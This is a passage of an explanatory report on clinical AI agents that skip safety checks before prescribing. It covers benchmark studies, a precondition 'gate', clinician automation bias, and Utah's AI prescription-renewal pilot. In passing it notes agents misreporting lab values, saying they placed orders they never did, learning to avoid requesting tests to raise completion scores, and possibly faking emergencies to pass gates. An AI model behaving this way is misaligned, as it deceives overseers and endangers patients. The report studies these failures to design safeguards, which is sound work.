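Language models acting as judges did better, but only when they could see what the agent had done. Ghafouri planted 416 errors of eight kinds, including the 38 deleted lookups, and gave six open-weight models both the faulty runs and the correct originals. The table covers the planted errors that left the agent's final answer unchanged, which include all the deleted lookups. The middle column shows how much more often the judges flagged the faulty version than the original.

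| What the judges saw | Faulty runs flagged more often by | Correct runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −1 point | 54% |
| The agent's requests and orders as well | 46 points | 39% |
| The record system's responses as well | 81 points | 7% |

The judges worked best alongside a rule-based checker that had the full record, and together they caught 97% of the planted errors. The checker required a laboratory lookup before any order that depended on one and before a decision that no order was needed. The study doesn't show how often agents skip lookups by themselves, because Ghafouri planted the errors and a script produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders.

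Conditional tasks are harder when the agent has to supply the threshold itself. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, wrote 200 such tasks, such as reviewing an elderly man's latest magnesium and ordering an intravenous replacement if it is "clinically low". Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 38% of them and GPT-4o-mini in 32%. The researchers, who work for the company Centific, call the results preliminary, and both models are old. The answer key may also contain mistakes. In an analysis of MedAgentBench runs, *ART* criticises agents for treating values of 2.0 to 2.2 mg/dL as "not low" in potassium tasks. Laboratories use mg/dL for magnesium, not potassium, and a magnesium of 2.0 mg/dL is normal.

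### Longer tasks and repeated runs

Real clinical work usually takes more than one lookup and one order. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 cases in which primary care doctors had consulted specialists. Its tasks need an average of 27 tool calls, and the record system carries out the agent's orders, so graders can check what the agent changed in the records. MedAgentBench, by contrast, only confirms that an order is readable and then tells the agent that the order succeeded.

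GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on an average attempt and 28% in all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed only about 10% in all three (0.463³). It therefore completed some tasks reliably, and its failures were concentrated in the others. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with 31.7% on an average attempt and 18% in all three.

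The failures correspond more to the later steps of a check than to the early ones. Of the checkpoints GPT-5.5 failed, 10.0% were failures to retrieve data and 42.5% were failures of clinical reasoning. In the reasoning failures, it typically reached roughly the right conclusion but left out a detail such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety caveat. Another 19.4% were failures to act, most often because the agent wrote the right action in its note but never placed the order. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record. In one case it said a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, although pantoprazole, a drug of that class, was in the chart.

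Jiang and colleagues allowed one attempt per task because a single wrong action can have serious consequences. But one attempt can't show whether an agent would do the same again. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on each of 50 MedAgentBench tasks with identical inputs. With more randomness allowed, Llama 3.1 8B placed an order at least once in 43 tasks. In 26 of these it ordered on some runs but not others, and in 28 it changed a dose, a code or a recorded value between runs. With almost no randomness, it ordered inconsistently in one of 21 tasks.

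The two models are far weaker than current ones, and each model's orders varied between runs only on tasks it failed at least once. The study therefore doesn't show that strong agents would vary their orders on tasks they pass. Its results are still a reason to put the check in a program that applies the same rule on every run.

### A gate as an algorithm

For each kind of order, the hospital keeps a list of conditions. Each condition has a source, which is where the gate must get the fact, and an age limit, after which the fact no longer counts. When the agent submits an order, the gate does the following:

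1. Find the condition list for the order. If there is none, send the order to a clinician.
2. Get the fact for each condition directly from its source, along with the time someone measured or confirmed it.
3. Mark the condition "unknown" if the fact is missing, too old, unreadable or contradictory. Otherwise compare it with the requirement and mark the condition "true" or "false".
4. If any condition is false, reject the order and return the reason.
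5. If none is false but at least one is unknown, hold the order. Look for a newer fact, request a test or ask a person, then return to step 2.
6. If all are true, place the order and save the facts, their dates and the version of the list.

An ordinary alert rule does nothing when a result is missing, whereas the gate blocks the order unless a result shows that, for example, the platelet count is high enough. The gate takes the count from the laboratory system rather than the agent's explanation, because an agent can misreport a value. Misreported values were the hardest errors for Ghafouri's judges to detect.

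Suppose the agent has calculated the woman's creatinine clearance correctly and orders enoxaparin 50 mg once a day. Her last platelet count was normal, at 210 billion per litre, but is nine days old. The age limits and platelet threshold below are illustrations, and a hospital would have to set its own.

| Condition | Source | Age limit | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heparin allergy or immune reaction | Allergy list, confirmed with the patient | This admission | None, confirmed today | True |
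| Dose fits her creatinine clearance | Creatinine, age, weight and sex | 24 hours | Clearance of 28, from this morning's blood test | True |
| Platelet count of at least 100 | Full blood count | 24 hours | 210, nine days ago | Unknown |
| No active bleeding or high risk of it | The treating doctor | 4 hours | "No", one hour ago | True |
| No recent or planned spinal procedure | Procedure orders and theatre list | Checked now | None | True |
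| No other drug that hinders clotting | Current medicines | Checked now | None | True |

The gate holds the order and searches for a newer count. It finds none, so it has the agent request a full blood count. When the laboratory reports 185 an hour later, the gate checks all six conditions again, since someone might have booked a lumbar puncture in the meantime. All six are now met, so the order goes through.

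A count of 70 would make the condition false. The gate would then send the order to the doctor, who would have to decide whether the woman can have enoxaparin with close monitoring or may be having an immune reaction to an earlier course of heparin. If the agent had ordered 50 mg every 12 hours, the kidney condition would have been false from the start, and the gate would have rejected the dose without waiting for the platelet count.

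### Blocking or permitting when a fact is unknown

Delaying treatment can harm patients, so holding every order with missing information may not be safest. Suppose agents submit 1,000 enoxaparin orders, 100 of the patients have no recent platelet count, and two of those 100 have a dangerously low count. If the gate allows orders without a recent count, both unsafe orders go through. Blocking all 100 stops those two but also delays treatment for 98 patients who could have had it safely.

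If the laboratory takes an hour, making 98 people wait is probably justified. If it is closed until morning, the wait could be ten hours, during which part of a clot may break off and travel to the lungs. The gate could then permit a single dose, request the count and hold the next dose until the result arrives. This compromise doesn't suit every condition. With a possible heparin allergy, for example, the first dose may be the dangerous one, and a doctor can settle the question by talking to the patient.

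How a system responds to a failed check should depend on the condition and the setting. Zheng, Chua and colleagues, in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, propose a system that can refuse, warn and log, or ask a clinician to confirm when a check fails. The system could not skip contraindication checks, even when they slow it down. Other checks could be compulsory in intensive care and only advisory at an outpatient appointment.

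Another disadvantage of letting orders through when test results are missing is that an agent could learn to avoid requesting tests. If a developer trains the agent on how many orders it completes, requesting a test gains it nothing, and the result might block the order.

### Emergency exceptions

Some orders can't wait until every precondition has been checked, such as a thrombolytic for a stroke patient who has no sign of a clotting problem. A gate that clinicians can't override could repeat the harm of the Philadelphia trial, in which a nearly hard stop delayed treatment for four patients. The hospital can write known exceptions into the conditions, for example by requiring the clotting test before a thrombolytic only when there is reason to suspect an abnormal result.

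Clinicians need a way to release a blocked order in an unforeseen emergency. Zheng, Chua and colleagues describe an override as justified when the rule permits exceptions and the override has a recorded reason and a responsible person's signature. Their system would log every override so that an auditor could later distinguish clinical judgement from software failure.

In the woman's case, the log might show that a named doctor released one 50 mg dose at 2.10 a.m. without a platelet count, because the laboratory's analyser was out of order and the woman was short of breath. The release would cover only that dose and the missing platelet count. It would not allow a double dose, because the gate already has her creatinine result.

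The agent should not be able to declare an emergency itself, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could then pass any gate by describing the case as urgent. The hospital should also count how often doctors release the orders that each condition blocks. If they release most of them, the condition is probably badly written, and keeping it would encourage doctors to dismiss blocks out of habit, as unnecessary alerts do.

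### Prompt instructions and checks in the tool layer

The easiest way to add a check is to write it in the agent's prompt, and this sometimes works very well. Agents in Mantravadi and colleagues' study often retrieved an old laboratory result because they hadn't sorted the results by date. After the researchers added an instruction to sort, success on lookup tasks rose from 42.5% to 100% for GPT-4o-mini and from 54.5% to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the instruction covered only one mechanical step, and the models still failed most of the threshold tasks. In the wound-care study, many errors remained despite a broader instruction not to assume unseen facts.

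Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, directly compared instructions with enforcement. They disrupted the tools that agents use to read and write records. A lookup might return an outdated result, another patient's result, or a provisional result that conflicted with the final one. An order might time out without showing whether the system had placed it.

MedGuard, their safeguard, sits between the agent and these tools. It rereads the record to confirm that a result is current, final and about the right patient. After a timeout, it compares the record before and after the order to decide whether to resend the order. The researchers counted a run as a safe success if the agent gave the right answer, made the required changes and made no forbidden ones.

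| Agent | No safeguard | Written recovery instructions | Extra evidence, but the agent decides | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 56.7% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 71.0% | 92.2% |

Written instructions clearly helped only Ministral, while MedGuard helped all three agents. With a fourth agent, Llama 3.1 8B, MedGuard had no clear advantage over instructions. The agents with written instructions could use the same tools as MedGuard, so MedGuard's benefit came mainly from a program running the checks every time. All the agents were small, and a stronger model might follow the instructions more reliably.

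More successes sometimes came with more forbidden changes to the record. Among the 202 tests that required a change, forbidden changes rose from 125 to 174 for Llama and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini, but fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma 3 12B. A weak agent that recovers from a failed lookup may get far enough to enter something wrong. MedGuard checks whether a laboratory result is valid, but it has no list of clinical preconditions to stop a bad order based on a valid result.

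Vague rejection messages can also keep an agent from completing its task. On one set of 732 tasks, Qwen3.5 completed 481 without MedGuard and only 297 with it. MedGuard had replaced detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, and the agent kept repeating invalid requests and never placed the order. A gate should therefore return a specific message such as "platelet count is nine days old; request a new one", not just "order blocked".

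### Required form fields

An ordering form can block submission until certain fields are filled in. For enoxaparin, these might be the creatinine, its date and the platelet count. A form is harder to ignore than a prompt, and its required fields show both doctors and agents which facts they need.

Record systems already reject orders with missing technical fields, and such rejections were the main cause of failure for the model that became *Cura 1T*. It often chose the right clinical action but left out a required field, entered a wrong code or submitted details that didn't match the request. Several rounds of work, including training on synthetic examples and a fix to the test's prompt, raised its success rate on MedAgentBench from 84.7% to 97.3%. A specialised version achieved the top score, and the released model scored slightly lower.

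This is evidence that a model can learn to complete an order correctly, but not that a required field makes the model verify a clinical fact. An agent, like a busy doctor, could enter a creatinine of 0.9 just because the form requires a number. A safer form would fill in the result and its date from the laboratory system, or accept "not available" as an answer and then hold the order.

### Guidelines as executable decision trees

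Hospitals can also turn a written guideline into a tree of questions that a program works through. *CPGPrompt* (Deng, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to convert guidelines on headache, back pain and prostate cancer into trees. GPT-4o then answered a yes-or-no question about the patient at each branch, and the program followed the answers to a referral or another action. It recorded every answer, so a reviewer could find the step where a case went wrong.

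The system identified all the patients who needed a referral, and its F1 scores for referral ranged from 0.85 to 1.00. These scores are less impressive than they look because most cases needed a referral: all 99 for back pain, 91 of 96 for prostate and 98 of 128 for headache. A program that referred everyone would score 1.00, 0.97 and 0.87, respectively.

Choosing the right pathway was harder, with F1 scores of 0.77 for prostate cancer, 0.72 for back pain and 0.47 for headache. Deng and colleagues attribute the better result for prostate cancer to its reliance on laboratory values. The system had trouble with symptoms headache patients did not have and with the timing of back pain. A language model wrote the test cases from the trees, so a mistake in a tree could also appear in the answer key.

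The most important weakness for skipped checks is that the program, as described, asks yes-or-no questions with no branch for "unknown". If a note doesn't mention whether a headache began suddenly, an answer of "no" would send the patient on as though someone had ruled the danger out. Adding a third branch that leads to a question or a test would make the tree much closer to a gate.

### Limits in the database or ordering interface

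A limit in the database applies to every order that reaches it, whatever the agent's prompt contains. Zheng, Chua and colleagues have published the most complete plan of this kind described here, but they haven't built it. A planner would turn each request into steps and insert checks before, during and after them. In their example, an agent looks for treatments for a patient with bowel cancer and a KRAS mutation. The drug cetuximab is contraindicated with that mutation, so the system would replace a recommendation for it with a logged warning.

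They expect most checks to be quick lookups that need little computation compared with running the language model. That is plausible for a creatinine result or a recorded mutation, but no one has yet measured how many unsafe orders the system would stop or how many safe ones it would delay. Zhan and colleagues' results are the nearest evidence that enforcement at this level can work, though they concern the validity of data rather than clinical conditions.

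Ordinary database checks can also let through orders with missing values. In SQL, the usual language for managing databases, comparing an empty field with a number gives "unknown", and a standard check constraint rejects an entry only if the condition is false. A constraint that the platelet count must be at least 100 would therefore accept an order with no platelet count. The designer has to add separate rules that the count and its date can't be empty.

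The interface must also give the agent an accurate reply. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same order for a test to two addresses on the MedAgentBench server. The server created the order at one address and rejected it at the other, but the benchmark sends agents a success message for both. A hospital agent that received a false success message would have no reason to try again, and the patient might go without the test.

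### Writing and maintaining the conditions

The sources for what goes on each list sometimes differ. The European and US texts on enoxaparin, for example, give different guidance for patients with very low creatinine clearance. Doctors and pharmacists, not a programmer, have to choose the threshold. The programmer then has to make sure that the gate compares it with creatinine clearance and not with eGFR.

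Zheng, Chua and colleagues suggest that hospitals share packages of machine-readable rules instead of each writing its own. Each package would have a version number, so an auditor could find out which rules applied on the day of an order. The packages would encode only the nearly automatic parts of a guideline and leave matters of judgement to clinicians. Sharing rules would save work, but it wouldn't guarantee the same protection everywhere. Hospitals with the same commercial prescribing rules got very different scores on the Leapfrog test.

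Language models can draft the lists, but people still have to check them. Deng and colleagues reviewed their automatically generated trees and found that the model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, and was less precise about time limits than about symptoms. A gate depends heavily on time limits. If a draft omitted the limit for the platelet count, the gate would accept the nine-day-old result.

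A hospital can test a list on past orders before using it, as Zheng, Chua and colleagues propose. For enoxaparin, pharmacists could review a sample of the orders the gate would have blocked and count how many were safe. They could also look for unsafe orders it would have let through. The hospital would need to repeat the test whenever a drug label changed or the laboratory renamed a result, since a gate that didn't recognize a new name for the platelet count would mark every count as unknown.

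### What a gate misses

A gate can't check a condition that isn't on its list. If the list for enoxaparin left out other drugs that hinder clotting, an order for a patient on aspirin and clopidogrel would meet every listed condition and pass. The log would make the order look more thoroughly checked than it was. Adding conditions reduces this risk, but each one may also hold up safe orders, so a list can't include everything that might matter.

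A wrong record can also make the gate fail. If the woman once had an immune reaction to heparin and only an old discharge letter mentions it, the gate will treat the allergy condition as met. A mistaken penicillin allergy label will instead block a drug that the patient could take. The gate can reduce such errors by requiring someone to confirm the allergy list with the patient, but it cannot detect a wrong answer given with confidence.

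The agent may also submit the wrong order. The errors Ghafouri planted include valid codes for the wrong drug and doses with the right number but the wrong unit. If the drug code is wrong, the gate would load the conditions for the wrong drug and might find them all true. It could then catch the error only if those conditions included a match between the drug and the reason for treatment.

Facts can change after the gate has approved an order, or reach the record late. If the gate approves an order at 9 a.m. and a surgeon books a spinal procedure at noon, the approval no longer holds, so the gate should check fast-changing conditions again just before the nurse gives the injection. Delayed records also caused problems for MedGuard. When Zhan and colleagues temporarily hid a completed order from the lookup meant to confirm it, all four agents they tested failed in all 60 cases.

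A gate acts only on orders that it receives, so it can block an unsafe magnesium dose but can't detect when an agent fails to order magnesium for a patient whose level is dangerously low. Ghafouri's severity rules put that omission in the highest category of potential harm when the level is below 1.0 mg/dL. A gate would also have missed the agents in Liu and colleagues' study that described the right treatment in a note but never ordered it. To catch these failures, the hospital needs a separate program that uses the patient's results to look for needed treatments that nobody has ordered.

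## Clinicians and pharmacists working with AI checks

When a gate can't establish a fact, it sends the order to a clinician. Clinicians also have to notice any conditions that nobody put on the gate's list. How well they do this may depend on whether the clinician decides first and an AI system reviews the decision, or the AI system makes a recommendation and the clinician reviews it. For the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot, a doctor might order enoxaparin 50 mg every 12 hours and get a warning about her kidneys. Or the doctor might receive that order as a suggestion and have to notice that nobody had checked her kidney function.

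### An AI reviewer in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review the officer's work during the visit.

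The tool runs whenever the officer finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another. It sends GPT-4o everything entered so far, along with a summary of local guidelines, and gets a reply in under three seconds on average. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

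Penda arrived at this timing by trial and error. In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then tried running the review when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

Penda set the tool to give a red alert when vital signs were missing, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Gaps in the patient's history also set off red alerts at first, but these came so often that Penda relaxed the threshold. Officers still reported some false alarms. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

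The tool can also prompt an examination. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it helped her find an infant's heart murmur, and said she would have missed it on any other day. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

### How physicians judged the errors

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

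The main results cover visits from March onwards. The paper reports the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. The approximate error rates in the last two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 28% | 19% |
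| Choice of tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

History-taking, where officers establish many of the preconditions for treatment, improved most. But the physicians saw only the notes, and by the end of the study officers with the tool wrote longer ones, about 600 characters compared with 490. Some of the improvement may come from officers writing down questions they would have asked anyway.

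Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether the notes contained an error. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians didn't know which group they were rating, so random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians, so independent results carry more weight.

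Having the tool was not enough to change treatment. During the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. The tool also ran for the comparison group with its alerts hidden, and in both groups 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with colleagues. Unresolved alerts fell to 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. Officers with the tool also set off fewer red alerts as the weeks passed, so they may have learned from it. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

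Penda's safety reports include checks that the tool missed. In one case an officer prescribed a drug that is contraindicated in the first three months of pregnancy, and the tool did not suggest a safer one. In others the officer never entered the relevant detail, so the tool could not check it. During the first month, an infant with low oxygen died. The tool had generated several red alerts recommending oxygen, but alerts did not display reliably at that stage, and it's unclear whether the officer saw them.

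### Patient outcomes and a later trial

Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no outcome data.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at the same clinics that measured outcomes more thoroughly. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or had received an inappropriate prescription.

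Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction partly because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so its results make a benefit that large unlikely but don't rule out a smaller one.

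The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They ignored a far smaller share of alerts than the prescribers in Birmingham, who overrode nearly all their allergy alerts, but the physicians considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified. Since most of the alerts were sound, the failures came largely at the last step of the check, when the result should change what the officer does. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may be one reason officers did not follow its advice more often.

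### Pharmacists with a language model in Singapore

Hospital pharmacists already review doctors' prescriptions, so a language model can assist that review. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested this with six pharmacists from two hospitals. The researchers wrote 40 fictional cases from 16 specialties and planted 91 prescribing errors in them, adapted from mistakes that pharmacists at their hospital had reported. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm.

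Each pharmacist reviewed seven or eight cases alone and a different seven or eight with a review by Claude 3.5 Sonnet attached. That model had done best of five in an earlier round. The pharmacists completed the two sets in random order, at least a day apart, and had 90 minutes for each. To get credit, a reviewer had to identify the error and propose an acceptable remedy that posed no risk to the patient.

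| Reviewer | All errors caught | Serious errors caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 51% | 52% | 35% |
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | about 44% | 52% |
| Pharmacist with the model | 61% | 66% | 57% |

The 44% is an estimate, calculated from the statement that the model raised the pharmacists' accuracy on serious errors by half.

The pairs did best in every column, and about two thirds of the model's flags were wrong when it worked alone, so the pharmacists must have rejected many of them. But the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). There were only 29 serious errors, so the gap between 52% and 66% is about four errors. The pairs also missed about a third of the serious errors.

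The model seemed to make the pharmacists less accurate on dosing errors, where they scored 52% alone and 43% with its help. The drop may be due to chance, but it is worrying because a skipped kidney check usually leads to a dosing error. Ong and colleagues note that the model's training was not limited to current dosing guidance, and that inaccurate AI predictions have also misled radiologists. A reference text would not necessarily help, since giving Claude the hospital's own drug guidance left its overall accuracy almost unchanged (49% compared with 51%).

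### Accepting wrong advice

The pharmacists had to review the model as well as the prescription. People in that position are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept automated recommendations without enough scrutiny.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier version of Penda's tool in real clinics. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found that the tool had made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Officers often ignored the tool's advice, leaving their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in their final notes. In 118 visits, changes to the notes fully removed a risk that the officer's first version had contained.

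Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 visits with this version and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, as the larger review found, the chance of finding none in about 100 would be well under one in a thousand. The two groups probably had different standards for harm, so any single reviewer's approval is weak evidence of safety.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training each worked through six fictional cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received error-free suggestions, while the other received suggestions in which the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes. About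 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted GPT-4o, and those given flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies that reviewers would score the answers without knowing which group the physicians were in. In a newsletter, Patel gives a secondhand figure of 14 to 18 percentage points for the drop in scores.

The comparison group in this trial received correct advice, so the result doesn't show that physicians would have done better alone. Other research suggests that they sometimes would. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI.

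Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which encouraged trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A good system would make fewer mistakes, but readers might then become even less watchful.

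Automation bias can lead clinicians to prescribe drugs that patients should not have. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

Despite these results, a clinician working with a model can miss fewer checks than one working alone. Suppose a doctor working alone forgets the kidney check for 10 patients in 100, and a model skips it for 5 in 100. If she caught 90% of the model's omissions, only one patient in 200 would miss the check. If she trusted the model and caught only 20%, four in 100 would miss it, still fewer than when she worked alone. But if the model skipped the check for 20 patients in 100, the same trusting doctor would let 16 of them go unchecked. Relying on the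 model is therefore safe only if it skips the check much less often than she does, and a hospital has to measure both rates to know that.

### Why a reviewer misses an omission

Most of this evidence concerns advice that contains something wrong. Dratsch and colleagues planted incorrect ratings, and NEJM Clinician's summary of the Pakistani trial doesn't separate false statements from omitted checks. Omissions are probably harder for a doctor to catch, because a recommendation that leaves out kidney function may contain no false statement. They were also harder to catch for the reviewing model trained on planted errors.

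Looking for omissions also takes more work. A doctor can check a false statement by looking up one fact, but to be sure nothing is missing she has to go through the whole decision herself, which uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. If that applies to omissions, doctors will defer to the tool most on the errors they most need to check for.

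AI advice can also come too early. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), an AI system suggested diagnoses while physicians were still questioning the patient, and the study found signs of overreliance. A physician who sees a plausible diagnosis that early might stop asking questions and miss a fact that only the patient knows.

### Showing each precondition to the reviewer

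One remedy is to display every precondition with its source, date and status next to the recommendation. The doctor then has to recognise a gap instead of remembering what should be there. If the last creatinine result for the woman with the leg clot were 11 months old and the model suggested the full dose, the doctor would see the result's date next to that dose.

| Precondition | Finding | Source | Date | Status |
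|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heparin allergy or immune reaction | None | Allergy list and the patient | Today | Met |
| Creatinine clearance of at least 30 for this dose | 41, from a creatinine of 0.9 | Laboratory | 11 months ago | Out of date |
| Adequate platelet count | 210 | Laboratory | This morning | Met |
| No active bleeding | No entry | None | None | Not established |

In prose, the model might have written "renal function adequate", which was true 11 months ago. The table clearly shows that the doctor needs a new creatinine result and has to ask about bleeding.

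How much the display helps depends on the kind of failure. It should work well when a fact is missing or outdated, because the row shows a gap or an old date. It should also help when a fact is overlooked, provided a program copies the value from the record. To help with a misinterpreted fact, the row needs to show the calculated clearance and the threshold as well as the creatinine.

The display could also do harm. If the model fills in the status column itself, it may write "met" without looking anything up, and a false "met" is more reassuring than no status at all. Like a gate's list, the display can also leave out a precondition. This one has no row for spinal procedures, and a doctor who sees the four rows may not think to ask about them. But doctors will skim a very long list. Putting unmet and unknown conditions at the top would help.

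No study described here has measured whether such a display helps clinicians catch skipped checks. Penda's red alerts for missing vital signs are the closest case, but Korom and colleagues don't report their effect separately. Research on explanations is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased responses greatly reduced the benefit, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compares formats of explanation in radiology, but those explanations give reasons for a diagnosis, not facts to establish before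 treatment. Unlike an explanation, a dated laboratory result can be checked against the record, so the display may do better than these studies suggest.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a trial in which physicians see the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. This could make physicians more careful with doubtful advice, but the signal wouldn't tell them what was missing. It could show high confidence in a dose even if the model never took kidney function into account.

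Patel suggests hiding the AI's recommendation until the clinician has recorded her own view. That would make the second arrangement resemble the first, because the clinician would decide before the AI system could influence her. It would take more time, and if she had forgotten the kidney check, she would still depend on the model or the display to remind her.

A trial could settle much of this. Two groups of clinicians would review the same recommendations, some of which skip a check. One group would see them as ordinary text and the other with the list of preconditions. If the list raised the share of skipped checks that clinicians caught from 40% to 60%, about 95 reviews of faulty recommendations in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trial would need somewhat more if each clinician reviewed several. Researchers should also count how often clinicians reject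 sound recommendations and how long the reviews take. In some cases the list should omit a necessary precondition, to test whether clinicians still look for it.

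## Autonomous prescription renewal and legal requirements

Since January 2026, Utah has been piloting an AI system that is eventually meant to renew prescriptions without a clinician approving each one first. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the pilot as the first in the nation. The system belongs to Doctronic, which also runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors.

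A 2024 law allows Utah to temporarily suspend certain rules for a company while the state studies the results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. The state and the company signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

### The checks before a renewal

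The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement requires it to establish the following facts before renewing.

| Fact to establish | How the system establishes it |
|---|---|
| The patient's identity | An outside identity service, probably CLEAR or ID.me |
| An existing prescription in the patient's name | A photograph of the label or pill bottle |
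| Whether a newer prescription has replaced it | A query to Surescripts, a national network of prescription records |
| The reason for the drug, how well it works and any side effects | Questions to the patient |
| Other medicines and supplements | Questions to the patient |
| Allergies | Questions to the patient |
| Recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the appropriate monitoring tests | Questions to the patient |

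According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the system also uses a commercial drug database, First Data Bank, to screen for interactions, allergies and contraindications. It therefore combines a language model with the kind of rules that hospital prescribing software uses.

If the system can't confirm the patient's identity or read the prescription, it turns the patient away. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. In both checks, a missing or contradictory fact stops the renewal. The clinical checks depend more on the model's judgement, because it has to recognise conflicting information, a complex case or a possible complication before it can make the required referral to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

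The approved list has 192 entries, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamins. It leaves out controlled substances and injections, so the system could not renew enoxaparin. But it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, anticoagulant tablets that treat the same kind of clot.

### Laboratory results

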